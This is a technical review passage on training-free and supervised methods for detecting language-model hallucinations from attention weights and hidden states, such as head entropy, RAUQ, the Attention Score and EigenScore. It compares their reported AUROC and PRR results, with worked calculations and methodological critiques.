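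When classifiers were trained and tested on the same question set, the average AUROC was 0.88 for head entropy and 0.86 for lookback ratios. In out-of-domain tests, where they were trained on one set and tested on the other two, the averages were 0.76 and 0.70. The paper reports this 0.06 difference as an 8.5% gain relative to the lookback score.

That average combines very different results across models. Out of domain, head entropy scored 0.80 or 0.81 on the Qwen3 models but only 0.68 on both Llama models. Its lead over lookback ratios was 0.12 on Qwen3 1.7B and 0.01 on Qwen3 32B. The comparison also favors head entropy, because TriviaQA and MedMCQA supply no passage that could support the answer. On those datasets, the lookback ratio can only compare attention to the question and instructions with attention to the few words of the answer.

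The later version of the paper covers five datasets, adding mathematics and claim verification, and includes a Gemma model. Head entropy and a supervised probe on hidden states both scored 0.87 in domain. Out of domain, head entropy scored 0.74, lookback ratios 0.65 and the probe 0.62. Attention spread therefore seems to transfer better than the other two signals, although its advantage over guessing still shrinks by about a third out of domain.

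Classifiers can also do worse when the model's sampling settings change. Ostmeier and colleagues trained classifiers on answers generated with almost no randomness, then tested them on answers sampled more freely. On TriviaQA the AUROC hardly changed. On MedMCQA it fell from 0.74 to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.94 to 0.70 for Qwen3 8B. This was a severe test, because the models' own accuracy had dropped to 18% and 12%, below the 25% expected from random choice among four options.

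### Predicting failure before the answer

Head entropy can also be averaged over the question alone, before the model has written anything. A classifier trained on these averages had a mean AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.63 for one trained on hidden states. The reported gain of 17.7% is again relative, and the absolute difference is 0.11. The entropy classifier worked much better on TriviaQA and MedMCQA (0.79 on each) than on HotpotQA (0.60).

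Such a score measures how likely the model is to fail on a question, not whether a particular answer is right. If the model answers "Sydney" on one attempt and "Canberra" on the next, both answers get the same score. The score is still useful for deciding whether to send a question to a stronger model before the first model generates an answer.

Ostmeier and colleagues also report that the score improves with model size, from 0.76 on Qwen3 8B to 0.81 on Qwen3 32B. But their per-dataset results for the 32B model omit HotpotQA, the hardest dataset. If the 32B average also omits it, part of the improvement comes from easier questions.

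The 0.63 for hidden states probably understates how well they can predict correctness. Ostmeier and colleagues took them from the final layer, and layers nearer the middle often work better. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on hidden states recorded after the model had read a trivia question but before it answered. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, these probes also predicted success on other kinds of factual questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that a linear probe can miss information when a model reasons at length before answering. On one such model, GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe predicted whether the majority of five attempts would be correct with an AUROC of 0.64, while a small neural network using the same hidden states reached 0.76.

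Any prediction made from the question also needs to be compared with a trivial baseline, such as length. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, but prompt length alone reached 0.66. This comparison matters even more for head entropy, because when a head spreads its attention evenly, its entropy rises with the number of tokens.

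### Distance from uniform attention

Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures the same property from the other end. For each row, the method computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform attention, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With T tokens, uniform attention gives each a weight of 1/T, so

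$$D(p \,\|\, u) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{1/T} = \log T + \sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i \log p_i = \log T - H(p)$$

where H is the Shannon entropy. High divergence means concentrated attention. For the peaked row of four weights it is 1.39 − 0.17, or 1.22, and for the uniform row it is 0.

If every text had the same length, divergence and Shannon entropy would be interchangeable, since a classifier could just reverse the sign. When lengths vary, they are not interchangeable, and length affects each measure for some heads. If the peaked row gains 96 tokens that receive no attention, its entropy stays at 0.17 but its divergence rises from 1.22 to 4.44. For a perfectly even head, divergence is 0 at any length, while entropy grows with length.

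Like Ostmeier and colleagues, van Dijk averages each head's value over the answer and trains a sparse logistic regression on answers marked right or wrong. The tests used Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B. AUROC was 0.89 to 0.91 on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 0.95 for Qwen3 4B but only 0.77 and 0.79 for the other two. Each TruthfulQA run used only 272 questions, fewer than the number of heads in any of the models. All the tests trained and evaluated the classifier on the same dataset, so they don't show whether it transfers to other datasets.

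On HotpotQA with Mistral 7B, divergence scored 0.78, and the best of nine other methods scored 0.71. But the other methods' scores came from an earlier paper, and several of those methods, such as perplexity (0.55), use no labels. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B, a supervised probe on hidden states scored 0.85, slightly higher than divergence at 0.84.

Van Dijk found that average divergence differed most between right and wrong answers in the middle layers. The classifier also chose 54% of its heads from the middle third of layers in Llama and 46% in Mistral, although in Qwen the middle and last thirds supplied equal shares. But no single region seems essential. On TriviaQA with Llama, removing the middle layers lowered AUROC only from 0.858 to 0.844, and removing the 50 most influential heads raised it to 0.872. Many heads evidently carry overlapping information. The classifier did not select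 any head on all four datasets or any layer-and-head position in all three models.

The answer's tokens were more informative (AUROC 0.87) than the question's (0.77) or the average over both (0.82). Within the answer, names and numbers had higher average divergence than other words. Van Dijk also reports that names make up 73% of the 1% of words with the most extreme divergence, but this is close to what chance would give. Names were 961 of the 1,445 words in the sample (67%), so a random 1%, or roughly 15 words, would include about 10 names, compared with the 11 Van Dijk found.

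### The direction changes between heads and models

Ostmeier and colleagues found that high head entropy counts towards a correct answer in some heads and towards a wrong one in others, which they say their theory doesn't fully explain. Without labels, one could average entropy over all heads and treat high values as a warning, but these opposite signals may cancel, as with lookback ratios. Suppose one head has an entropy of 1 on right answers and 2 on wrong ones, and another has the reverse. Each separates the answers perfectly, but their average is always 1.5.

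In the February version, statistics that needed no labels were much weaker than the trained classifier and inconsistent across datasets. The best of them scored 0.07 to 0.21 lower, though the gap was smaller on MedMCQA with Llama 3.2 3B, where the classifier scored 0.72 and average token probability scored 0.68. The statistics tested were token probability, output entropy, the model's stated confidence and an attention score from an earlier method. The comparison didn't include a plain average of head entropy.

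Classifier coefficients can exaggerate the conflict between heads, so it is useful to compare right and wrong answers directly. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for four models on open-domain questions. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, attention was on average more widely spread when the answer was wrong. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, the spread was almost the same for right and wrong answers. Most heads in these two models gave more weight to the current token when the answer was wrong, while most heads in Llama and Mistral gave it less. Widely spread attention is therefore some evidence of error in two of the models and almost none in the other two.

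Jalilifard and colleagues also trained a classifier that combines entropy with measures of how much weight tokens give to each other. It scored between 0.74 and 0.85, but including entropy raised the score by less than 0.02. They note that attention sinks can distort such measurements. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the first token of the prompt has very low entropy, even though it isn't attending to anything relevant to the question.

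Extremely concentrated attention can also accompany errors. In van Dijk's data, the highest divergence values were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. According to the paper, a model that lacks knowledge may spread its attention evenly, while a confidently wrong model may concentrate on a misleading word. Both explanations are plausible, but together they fit almost any result, and they don't help a user without labels tell which case applies.

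Even two summaries of the same attention entropies can predict opposite outcomes. More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, studied small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. They averaged attention entropy over all heads and layers at each step, then took the mean and the maximum over the whole solution. In their classifier, a high maximum predicted failure, while the mean had a coefficient of the opposite sign. The maximum may partly reflect length, since a longer solution has more steps at which entropy can peak and more tokens to spread attention over. They call the measure unsupervised, but their AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.70 come from a logistic regression trained on solutions labelled right or wrong. Output probabilities and entropy, combined in the same way, scored 0.58 to 0.69.

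Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested a plain average of attention entropy without a classifier. The score averages the Shannon entropy of attention at the answer's last token over the heads of one layer, and high values count as a sign of error. Aiersilan ran three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on right and wrong answers supplied by the datasets. On HaluEval-QA, which provides a passage of background knowledge with each question, the score reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.94. On three datasets without such a passage, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, even though Aiersilan reported the best of three layers, a choice that requires labels. Supervised probes scored at least 0.90 in every case.

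The high scores on HaluEval-QA came from the first layer. Attention in that layer depends only on the tokens and their positions, because no earlier layer has combined them. Its entropy probably reflects surface features of the supplied answers, such as their length or how many words they share with the passage, more than any judgement about whether they are true.

A plain average has done better on answers that models wrote themselves. In the later version of their paper, Ostmeier and colleagues averaged head entropy over all heads, without a classifier, and obtained a mean AUROC of 0.74 across five models. Individual models ranged from 0.54 to 0.82.

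## Can attention weights score an answer with no labels at all?

Averaging head entropy is one way to score an answer from attention without training. Two better-known formulas use only one weight from each attention row. The Attention Score is computed from these weights alone, and it did little better than guessing in a comparison on twelve datasets. RAUQ combines them with token probability and does slightly better than token probability by itself.

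### The Attention Score

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024) proposed the Attention Score in *LLM-Check*, alongside other training-free scores based on hidden states and output probabilities. It starts from a table of one head's weights, with a row for each token. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero and the table is a lower-triangular matrix. For a text of three tokens it might be

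$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0.3 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.3 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant of a matrix is a sum of signed products, each of which takes one entry from every row and every column. Only the first entry in the first row is non-zero, so any product that doesn't vanish has to use it. The second row can't use the first column again, so it must use its second entry, which leaves the third row with its third. Only the product of the diagonal survives: 1 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so for m tokens

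$$\frac{1}{m}\log\det A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log a_{jj}$$

which is −0.94 here. Averaging this over the heads in a layer gives the Attention Score.

The entry $a_{jj}$ is the weight that token j gives to itself, so the score measures how much tokens attend to themselves. Sriramanan and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of error. In their example, two versions of an article about a dinosaur documentary differ in a few details, including the channel, which is the National Geographic Channel in the false version and the Discovery Channel in the true one. The average logarithm of $a_{jj}$ over the channel's name was −5.83 in the false version and −6.60 in the true one, or typical weights of about 0.003 and 0.001. Sriramanan and colleagues argue that a model's internals should react to false text, but they don't explain why false text should raise self-attention.

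The score still depends on length after dividing by m. If a head spreads its attention evenly, token j gives itself a weight of 1/j, and the average logarithm of these weights is −1.51 for a text of 10 tokens but −3.64 for one of 100. Shorter texts would therefore look more erroneous.

On FAVA, a collection of passages with errors marked by people, the attention score had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama-2-7B and 0.68 for Llama-3-8B, while perplexity had 0.53 for both. But these results come from different layers, 21 and 23, and performance can vary widely between layers, so a user would need labeled texts to choose one. On the news summaries in RAGTruth, the AUROC was only 0.54 for Llama-2-7B's own summaries and 0.58 for summaries by four other models. When another model had inserted errors into correct passages, the AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.74 for perplexity.

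### The observation behind RAUQ

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues introduced RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification) in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in the Portrait of Henry VIII. The correct answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model's answer included "falcon". Most attention heads in layer 29 gave little weight to the preceding token throughout the answer. Head 25 gave it a lot of weight, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply.

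Vazhentsev and colleagues also found the pattern when they compared right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA, but only in the head that attended most to the preceding token. Attention to tokens more than two positions back barely differed. They suggest that attention to the preceding token keeps a sentence locally coherent, and that a model relies more on general associations when it is making something up. They did not test this explanation separately.

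It is not entirely clear which weight they measured. They say the Attention Score also uses attention to the previous token, but *LLM-Check* defines it by each token's attention to itself. The confusion may come from how the steps are labeled. To write "falcon", the model reads the token before it and computes that token's attention row. LM-Polygraph, a software library for uncertainty scores, stores this row under "falcon" (*Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.greedy_probs*). The library's RAUQ code then looks up the row's entry for the preceding token, which appears to be the weight that token gives to itself.

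If the published experiments used the same convention, RAUQ and the Attention Score interpret the same weights in opposite ways, since RAUQ treats low self-attention as the warning sign. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because RAUQ uses one selected head per layer and the Attention Score averages over all of them. The convention would also mean that the weight was computed before the model chose "falcon", as with the lookback ratio, so the drop could only mark a place where an error was likely.

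### Computing the score

RAUQ first picks one head in each layer. For an answer of N tokens, it takes the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token:

$$h_l = \arg\max_h \frac{a^{(h)}_2 + a^{(h)}_3 + \cdots + a^{(h)}_N}{N-1}$$

Here $a^{(h)}_i$ is the weight that head h of layer l gives to the preceding token at token i. This head-selection step needs no labels and usually picks the same heads. In layers 12 and 13 of Llama 3.1 8B, it picked the same head for every answer in both a translation dataset and a question-answering dataset. Choosing the best head in each layer with 100 validation examples per task gave an average result of 0.394, no better than the 0.395 from the automatic choice.

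The second step gives each token a confidence $c_i$. The first token's confidence is its probability $p_1$. After that, the formula mixes the token's own probability with the previous token's confidence, multiplied by the attention weight $a_i$ in the selected head:

$$c_i = \alpha p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}$$

The idea is that a model can be very sure of a word that follows from an earlier mistake, so doubt about the earlier word should carry forward. The default for α in ordinary base models is 0.2. With made-up numbers, the calculation for a four-token answer is:

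| Token | Probability | Attention | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | 0.9 | none | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| holds | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.90 | 0.59 |
| a | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.59 | 0.51 |
| falcon | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.51 | 0.18 |

The layer's uncertainty is the average negative logarithm of these confidences:

$$u_l = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log c_i$$

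Here it is 0.75. If the attention at "falcon" had stayed at 0.7, it would have been 0.54. The average negative log-probability is 0.20 in both cases, so the difference comes only from the attention weight. The final score is the highest $u_l$ among the middle third of the layers, which is layers 10 to 22 in Llama 3.1 8B.

The confidence $c_i$ is not a probability, and it can fall along the answer even when the model gives every token probability 1. If every attention weight is 0.6, for example, the confidences for such an answer are 1, 0.68, 0.53 and 0.45 for the first four tokens, and they level off at 0.38. The uncertainty is 0 for a one-token answer, 0.45 for four tokens and 0.85 for twenty, so averaging over the tokens doesn't fully correct for length.

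Labels played a small part in the design. Vazhentsev and colleagues noticed the direction of the effect by comparing graded answers from TruthfulQA, which is also one of their test sets. They chose α on a small set of examples for Llama 3.1 8B from outside the test data, then used that value for all base models and datasets. Performance on most datasets was best with α between 0.2 and 0.5, so the exact value matters little. A user can compute the score without labels but would still need some to set a threshold.

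### How well it works

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared RAUQ with 15 other methods on nine models and 12 datasets: seven for question answering, three for summarisation and two for translation. One of the other methods was Focus, a 2023 method by Zhang and colleagues that also uses attention to pass uncertainty from token to token.

The main metric was the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It measures how much the average answer quality improves as the most uncertain answers are discarded, up to half of them. Suppose six of ten answers are right. Discarding two wrong ones raises the accuracy from 60% to 75%, while discarding two at random leaves it at 60% on average. A PRR of 0 means that discarding by the score is no better than discarding at random, and 1 means that it always removes the worst answers first. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as it is for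 translations.

These are the mean PRRs over the twelve datasets for the four main models:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Falcon 3 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Score | 0.069 | 0.078 | 0.087 | 0.094 |
| Focus | 0.331 | 0.264 | 0.392 | 0.278 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.342 | 0.291 | 0.357 | 0.301 |
| Perplexity | 0.370 | 0.331 | 0.385 | 0.326 |
| RAUQ | 0.413 | 0.335 | 0.422 | 0.351 |

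RAUQ has the highest mean for all four models, but its lead over perplexity ranges from 0.043 on Llama to 0.004 on Qwen. The average lead is smaller when measured by AUROC (0.716 for RAUQ and 0.710 for perplexity). The paper gives RAUQ's mean PRR on Llama as 0.388, 0.395 and 0.413 in different comparisons, so a difference of one or two hundredths is weak evidence that one method is better.

RAUQ seems to offer consistency. Perplexity works badly on some datasets, and the probability of the whole answer works badly on others. With Llama on SciQ, a set of science questions, perplexity scored 0.24, whole-answer probability 0.46 and RAUQ 0.51. On SamSum, a set of dialogue summaries, they scored 0.46, 0.05 and 0.46. Choosing the better of perplexity and whole-answer probability for each dataset would give a mean of 0.406, close to RAUQ's 0.413, but a user without labels wouldn't know which to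 choose.

Translation produced the clearest gains. On German-to-English translation with Llama, RAUQ scored 0.51 and perplexity 0.42. The results for question answering were less consistent. With Llama 3.1 70B, eight of the fourteen other methods tested, including whole-answer probability, did better than RAUQ. On TruthfulQA with Qwen, RAUQ's PRR was −0.02, slightly worse than discarding answers at random.

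Vazhentsev and colleagues also read some of Llama's TruthfulQA answers. Of the 20 answers with the highest RAUQ uncertainty scores, 19 were wrong. Of the 20 with the lowest scores, half were wrong, and most of those repeated common misconceptions. On this dataset, a high score was good evidence of an error, but a low score was no evidence that the answer was correct.

The Attention Score did much worse here than in *LLM-Check*, with an average AUROC of 0.54. Including the prompt's tokens may be part of the reason, since leaving them out improved the result. The way the score is computed also varies. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.attention_score* adds up the logarithms without dividing by length and treats high self-attention as a sign of confidence, the opposite of Sriramanan and colleagues' reading. Vazhentsev and colleagues report using the official implementation,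 so their results may not come from the LM-Polygraph code. In any case, reversing the score would not make it useful, because its average AUROC is so close to 0.5.

### How much comes from attention?

Vazhentsev and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method on Llama 3.1 8B, which gives a fairly direct answer:

| Score | Mean PRR |
|---|---|
| Attention Score | 0.069 |
| Attention Score, answer tokens only | 0.101 |
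| Attention Score, answer tokens and selected heads only | 0.144 |
| RAUQ without attention weights | 0.330 |
| Perplexity | 0.370 |
| RAUQ without the previous confidence | 0.388 |
| RAUQ | 0.413 |

With the prompt left out, selecting heads raises the Attention Score's mean from 0.101 to 0.144, so the choice of head matters. But attention alone falls far short of perplexity, which uses only token probabilities and reaches 0.370. Combining the two adds 0.043. Passing confidence along without weighting it by attention does worse than perplexity alone, so the attention weights have to control how much is passed.

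The gain may not depend on attention weights specifically. Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried replacing the weights with scores from Layer Integrated Gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of a network contributes to its output. The mean PRR over seven datasets fell only from 0.444 to 0.440.

Attention matters even less in the version of RAUQ for instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. This version replaces token probability with a confidence based on output entropy and sets α to 0.9. When confidence is steady, the attention term supplies a fraction $(1-\alpha)a$ of it. For an attention weight of $a = 0.6$, that is 48% in the base version and 6% in this one. On two instruction-tuned models, GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average PRR was 0.379 for RAUQ and 0.365 for average output entropy.

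### Related scores

Focus combines attention with token probability and entropy, but it has more parts than RAUQ. It uses a separate proxy model to read the text, accounts for word rarity and looks for names. Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested a simplified version that keeps only the attention signals and token probabilities. Its average PRR over the four main models was 0.33, compared with 0.32 for full Focus, so the extra parts did not help overall. They did help on medical questions with Gemma, where full Focus scored 0.51 and the simplified version 0.17.

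In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) kept RAUQ's recurrence but replaced attention to the preceding token with average attention to the input. They tested six instruction-tuned models and report that this version is better at finding answers that contradict or go beyond a supplied text. Scores that compare several sampled answers generally failed to detect such errors, but worked for questions answered from memory.

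Attention may account for little of this. The average weight on an input of 100 tokens can't exceed 0.01, because the weights sum to at most 1. With α at 0.2, the attention term adds at most 0.008 to a token's confidence, which matters only for tokens with very low probability. Hajji and colleagues also tried averaging over all earlier tokens. A token's weights over the whole text always sum to 1, so this average depends almost entirely on the text's length, whatever the head attends to.

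Another approach checks whether attention changes when the model answers the same question again. *RePPL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples ten answers to each question. It uses the attention maps to estimate how much each question token contributed to each answer, then divides the standard deviation of each token's estimates by their mean. If a token's contribution is 0.10 in every sample, the result is 0. If it is 0.02, 0.10 and 0.18 in three samples, the result is 0.65. The method then converts these values into confidences and takes their average negative logarithm, as in perplexity.

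RePPL multiplies this by a modified perplexity of the model's main answer. The modified version divides the sum of the answer's negative log-probabilities by the average length of the sampled answers instead of by the answer's own length. Huang and colleagues had noticed that the main answer tends to be shorter than the samples when the model is certain. The method therefore partly measures answer length and disagreement between samples.

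In Huang and colleagues' tests across four question-answering datasets, RePPL had an AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compared with 0.74 for perplexity and 0.78 for the best other method. RePPL needs ten extra answers but no labels. In the same tests, an attention score had an AUROC of 0.75 on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests on CoQA, the Attention Score had a PRR of −0.03 for the base version of the same model. The two papers also grade answers differently. Huang and colleagues count an answer as wrong unless a text-comparison model rates it at least 0.9 similar to the reference. This rule could penalise long answers, which would favour any score that depends on length.

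### What it takes to read the weights

RAUQ adds almost no computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, an average answer took 1.16 seconds without it and 1.17 seconds with it, an increase of 0.3%. Methods that sample several answers took between five and nine times as long as generating one answer without RAUQ. The Attention Score is also quick to compute, taking 0.22 seconds per text for all the layers of Llama-2-7B.

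Attention weights are harder to get, because a company that offers its model only through an online service doesn't normally expose them. The user needs a model with open weights, or can run the closed model's answer through one. Sriramanan and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to score other models' summaries this way, and the Attention Score's AUROC was 0.64 for GPT-4's summaries and 0.55 for Mistral-7B's. The attention weights then come from the open model, which may have learned different facts from the model that generated the answer.

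Even when a model's weights are open, its attention weights are unavailable if the software discards them, as FlashAttention and similar fused code normally do. LM-Polygraph collects no attention weights when it runs a model through vLLM, a popular program for serving models quickly. A user may therefore have to switch to slower attention code, and the 0.3% figure might not include that slowdown.

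Memory becomes a problem for long answers. LM-Polygraph reserves a square table for every attention head, with a row and a column for each token of the answer. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so an answer of 128 tokens takes about 17 million entries and one of 10,000 tokens would take about 100 billion. Most of this space is wasted, because *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.rauq* uses only one entry per row. Specialized software could save just those entries as the model writes, or about ten million for the longer answer. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested answers of at most 256 tokens, far shorter than many reasoning traces.

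## What does disagreement among sampled hidden states reveal?

A model that is guessing tends to give different answers to the same question. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this tendency in EigenScore, a training-free score that compares the hidden states of several sampled answers instead of their words. On short factual questions, EigenScore detects wrong answers well above chance, but only about as well as a method that groups the answers by meaning. On mathematics, it has done no better than chance.

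### From ten answers to one number

For each question, the model samples K answers. Chen and colleagues represent each answer by one vector, the hidden state of its last token in the middle layer. On CoQA, middle layers worked better than the first or last layers, and the last token worked better than averaging over all tokens.

They then build a K × K matrix Σ. Its entry for answers i and j is the dot product of their two vectors, which is large when the vectors point the same way. EigenScore is the regularised log-determinant of this matrix, divided by K:

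$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log(\lambda_i + \alpha)$$

The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of Σ measure how far the answers spread in each of K independent directions. If the answers are alike, one eigenvalue is large and the rest are close to zero. If they differ, several eigenvalues are large and the score is higher, which counts as a sign of error.

Two answers with the same wording have the same vector, so one eigenvalue is zero and its logarithm is undefined. Adding a regulariser, α = 0.001, to every eigenvalue avoids this. It also limits how much an exact repeat can lower the score.

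Here are two cases with three answers each, in two dimensions, using base-10 logarithms:

| Answers | Vectors | Eigenvalues plus 0.001 | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | (1, 0), (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1) | 3.001, 0.021, 0.001 | −1.40 |
| Different | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) | 2.001, 1.001, 0.001 | −0.90 |

The third eigenvalue is at the minimum in both cases, because a plane has only two independent directions. Without the regulariser, both determinants would be zero, so the score could not distinguish the two cases.

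Chen and colleagues call Σ a covariance matrix, but where an ordinary covariance subtracts the average of all the answer vectors from each one, their formula subtracts the average of each vector's own coordinates. The example omits this step because it would put all two-dimensional vectors on a single line. In LLaMA-7B, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, the step removes only one.

Different wordings of the same answer also raise the score. When asked when Mass stopped being said in Latin, LLaMA-7B gave the year 1969 in nine of ten samples, but phrased it in several ways, such as "1969", "in 1969" and "around 1969". The samples contained six distinct wordings, and six eigenvalues were above the minimum. The score of −1.59 was high enough to count as a warning, despite the agreement on 1969.

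### The original results

Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, sampling ten answers per question. The questions came from CoQA and SQuAD, which supply a passage with each question, and from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which do not. Chen and colleagues graded the model's main answer under two separate rules. The first counted it as correct if a text-comparison model rated its similarity to the reference answer above 0.9, and the second if its word overlap with the reference, measured by ROUGE-L, exceeded 0.5.

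EigenScore's AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.84 for every model and dataset under both rules. These are the results for LLaMA-7B under the similarity rule:

| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.728 | 0.834 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |

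Lexical similarity is the most informative comparison because it uses the same ten samples but measures only how many words they share. EigenScore's lead over it is therefore a rough estimate of what the hidden states add. The lead on CoQA is 0.056 under the similarity rule and 0.030 under the overlap rule. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, the lead is close to zero.

For their worked examples from Natural Questions, Chen and colleagues used labels to choose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, which was −1.74.

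### When the model repeats its mistake

EigenScore cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. When asked what the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were called, LLaMA-7B correctly answered "electors" ten times. When asked which team had won the most Stanley Cups, it answered "the detroit red wings" ten times, although the right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. Both questions scored −2.63, so no threshold could separate the correct answer from the wrong one.

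Sriramanan and colleagues object to sampling methods in general because they assume that errors vary between samples, while models often repeat similar errors. The reversed result on TruthfulQA in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison fits this objection. Chen and colleagues reported 77% to 81% accuracy on TruthfulQA, but they put 5 to 50 examples from the same dataset in the prompt and used labels to choose the threshold.

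Chen and colleagues proposed feature clipping to deal with repeated errors. Some coordinates of the hidden state in the second-to-last layer take extreme values, which they suspected make the model overconfident. Their method keeps a running store of 3,000 token vectors, sets cut-offs for each coordinate at the highest and lowest 0.2% of stored values, and moves anything more extreme back to the cut-off. Clipping happens during generation, so it changes the answers themselves, ideally making them vary when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

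Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012 across two models and two datasets. In most cases, it raised lexical similarity's AUROC by slightly more. On CoQA with LLaMA-7B, applying clipping to both methods reduced EigenScore's lead over lexical similarity from 0.056 to 0.038. The benefit also depends on how the cut-offs are set. With cut-offs computed in advance from a batch of examples, EigenScore scored 0.753 on Natural Questions, slightly below its 0.759 without clipping.

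The paper's examples show a benefit and a risk of clipping. Without clipping, all ten of LLaMA-7B's answers gave Freddie Mercury as the singer on "The Great Gig in the Sky". With clipping, one of the ten gave the actual singer, Clare Torry, but the EigenScore was still too low to trigger a warning. For a question about who the player is in *Assassin's Creed 4*, clipping replaced ten identical answers of "Edward Kenway" with a mixture of names, and EigenScore then flagged the answer. Chen and colleagues count this as a success because the reference answer was "third-person perspective", but Edward Kenway is the game's main character, so clipping had made the model less consistent on a question it had answered correctly.

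### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, also samples several answers but uses their text. As *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a second language model groups answers that mean the same thing. The score is the entropy of the groups' probabilities. In the simplest version, each group's probability is its share of the samples, while the full version also uses the token probabilities.

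If seven of ten answers are Sydney and three are Canberra, the simple version gives −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3, or 0.61 with natural logarithms. If the seven Sydney answers were all worded differently instead of identically, this result would stay the same, provided the second model grouped them correctly, but EigenScore would be higher.

Chen and colleagues expected hidden states to have two advantages over sorting answers into groups. Comparing hidden states wouldn't require a second model to interpret the answers, and distances between vectors could reflect degrees of similarity, whereas grouping only records whether two answers belong together. They also argue that a hidden state contains information about meaning that is lost when the model converts it into words. In one example, they asked LLaMA-7B from whom the United States won its independence, and its samples included "britain",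 "england" and "great britain". Four other measures, including lexical similarity, wrongly flagged the answer, but EigenScore did not.

On CoQA, they reported that EigenScore beat semantic entropy by 0.06 to 0.09 under the similarity rule. However, they copied the semantic entropy results from an earlier paper instead of running the method themselves. Wang, Wei and colleagues ran both on the same questions, with ten samples each and a word-overlap rule for grading. The gap nearly disappeared:

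| Model | Semantic entropy | EigenScore | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.759 | 0.762 | 0.764 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.750 | 0.752 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.774 | 0.771 | 0.777 |

These are mean AUROCs over four question-answering datasets. The differences are too small to show that hidden states add much to a comparison of meanings. The practical advantage of hidden states is that they don't require the second model, and skipping it saved about two seconds per question.

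### Effective rank

Effective rank, the method that Wang, Wei and colleagues propose, also measures spread across sampled answers but needs no regulariser. It puts the answer vectors side by side in a matrix and finds the matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues in the earlier example before the 0.001 is added. It then divides each by their total and takes the exponential of the entropy:

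$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

For the nearly identical answers in the earlier example, the singular values are 1.73 and 0.14 and the effective rank is 1.31. For the different answers, the singular values are 1.41 and 1 and the effective rank is 1.97, close to the maximum of 2 for vectors in a plane.

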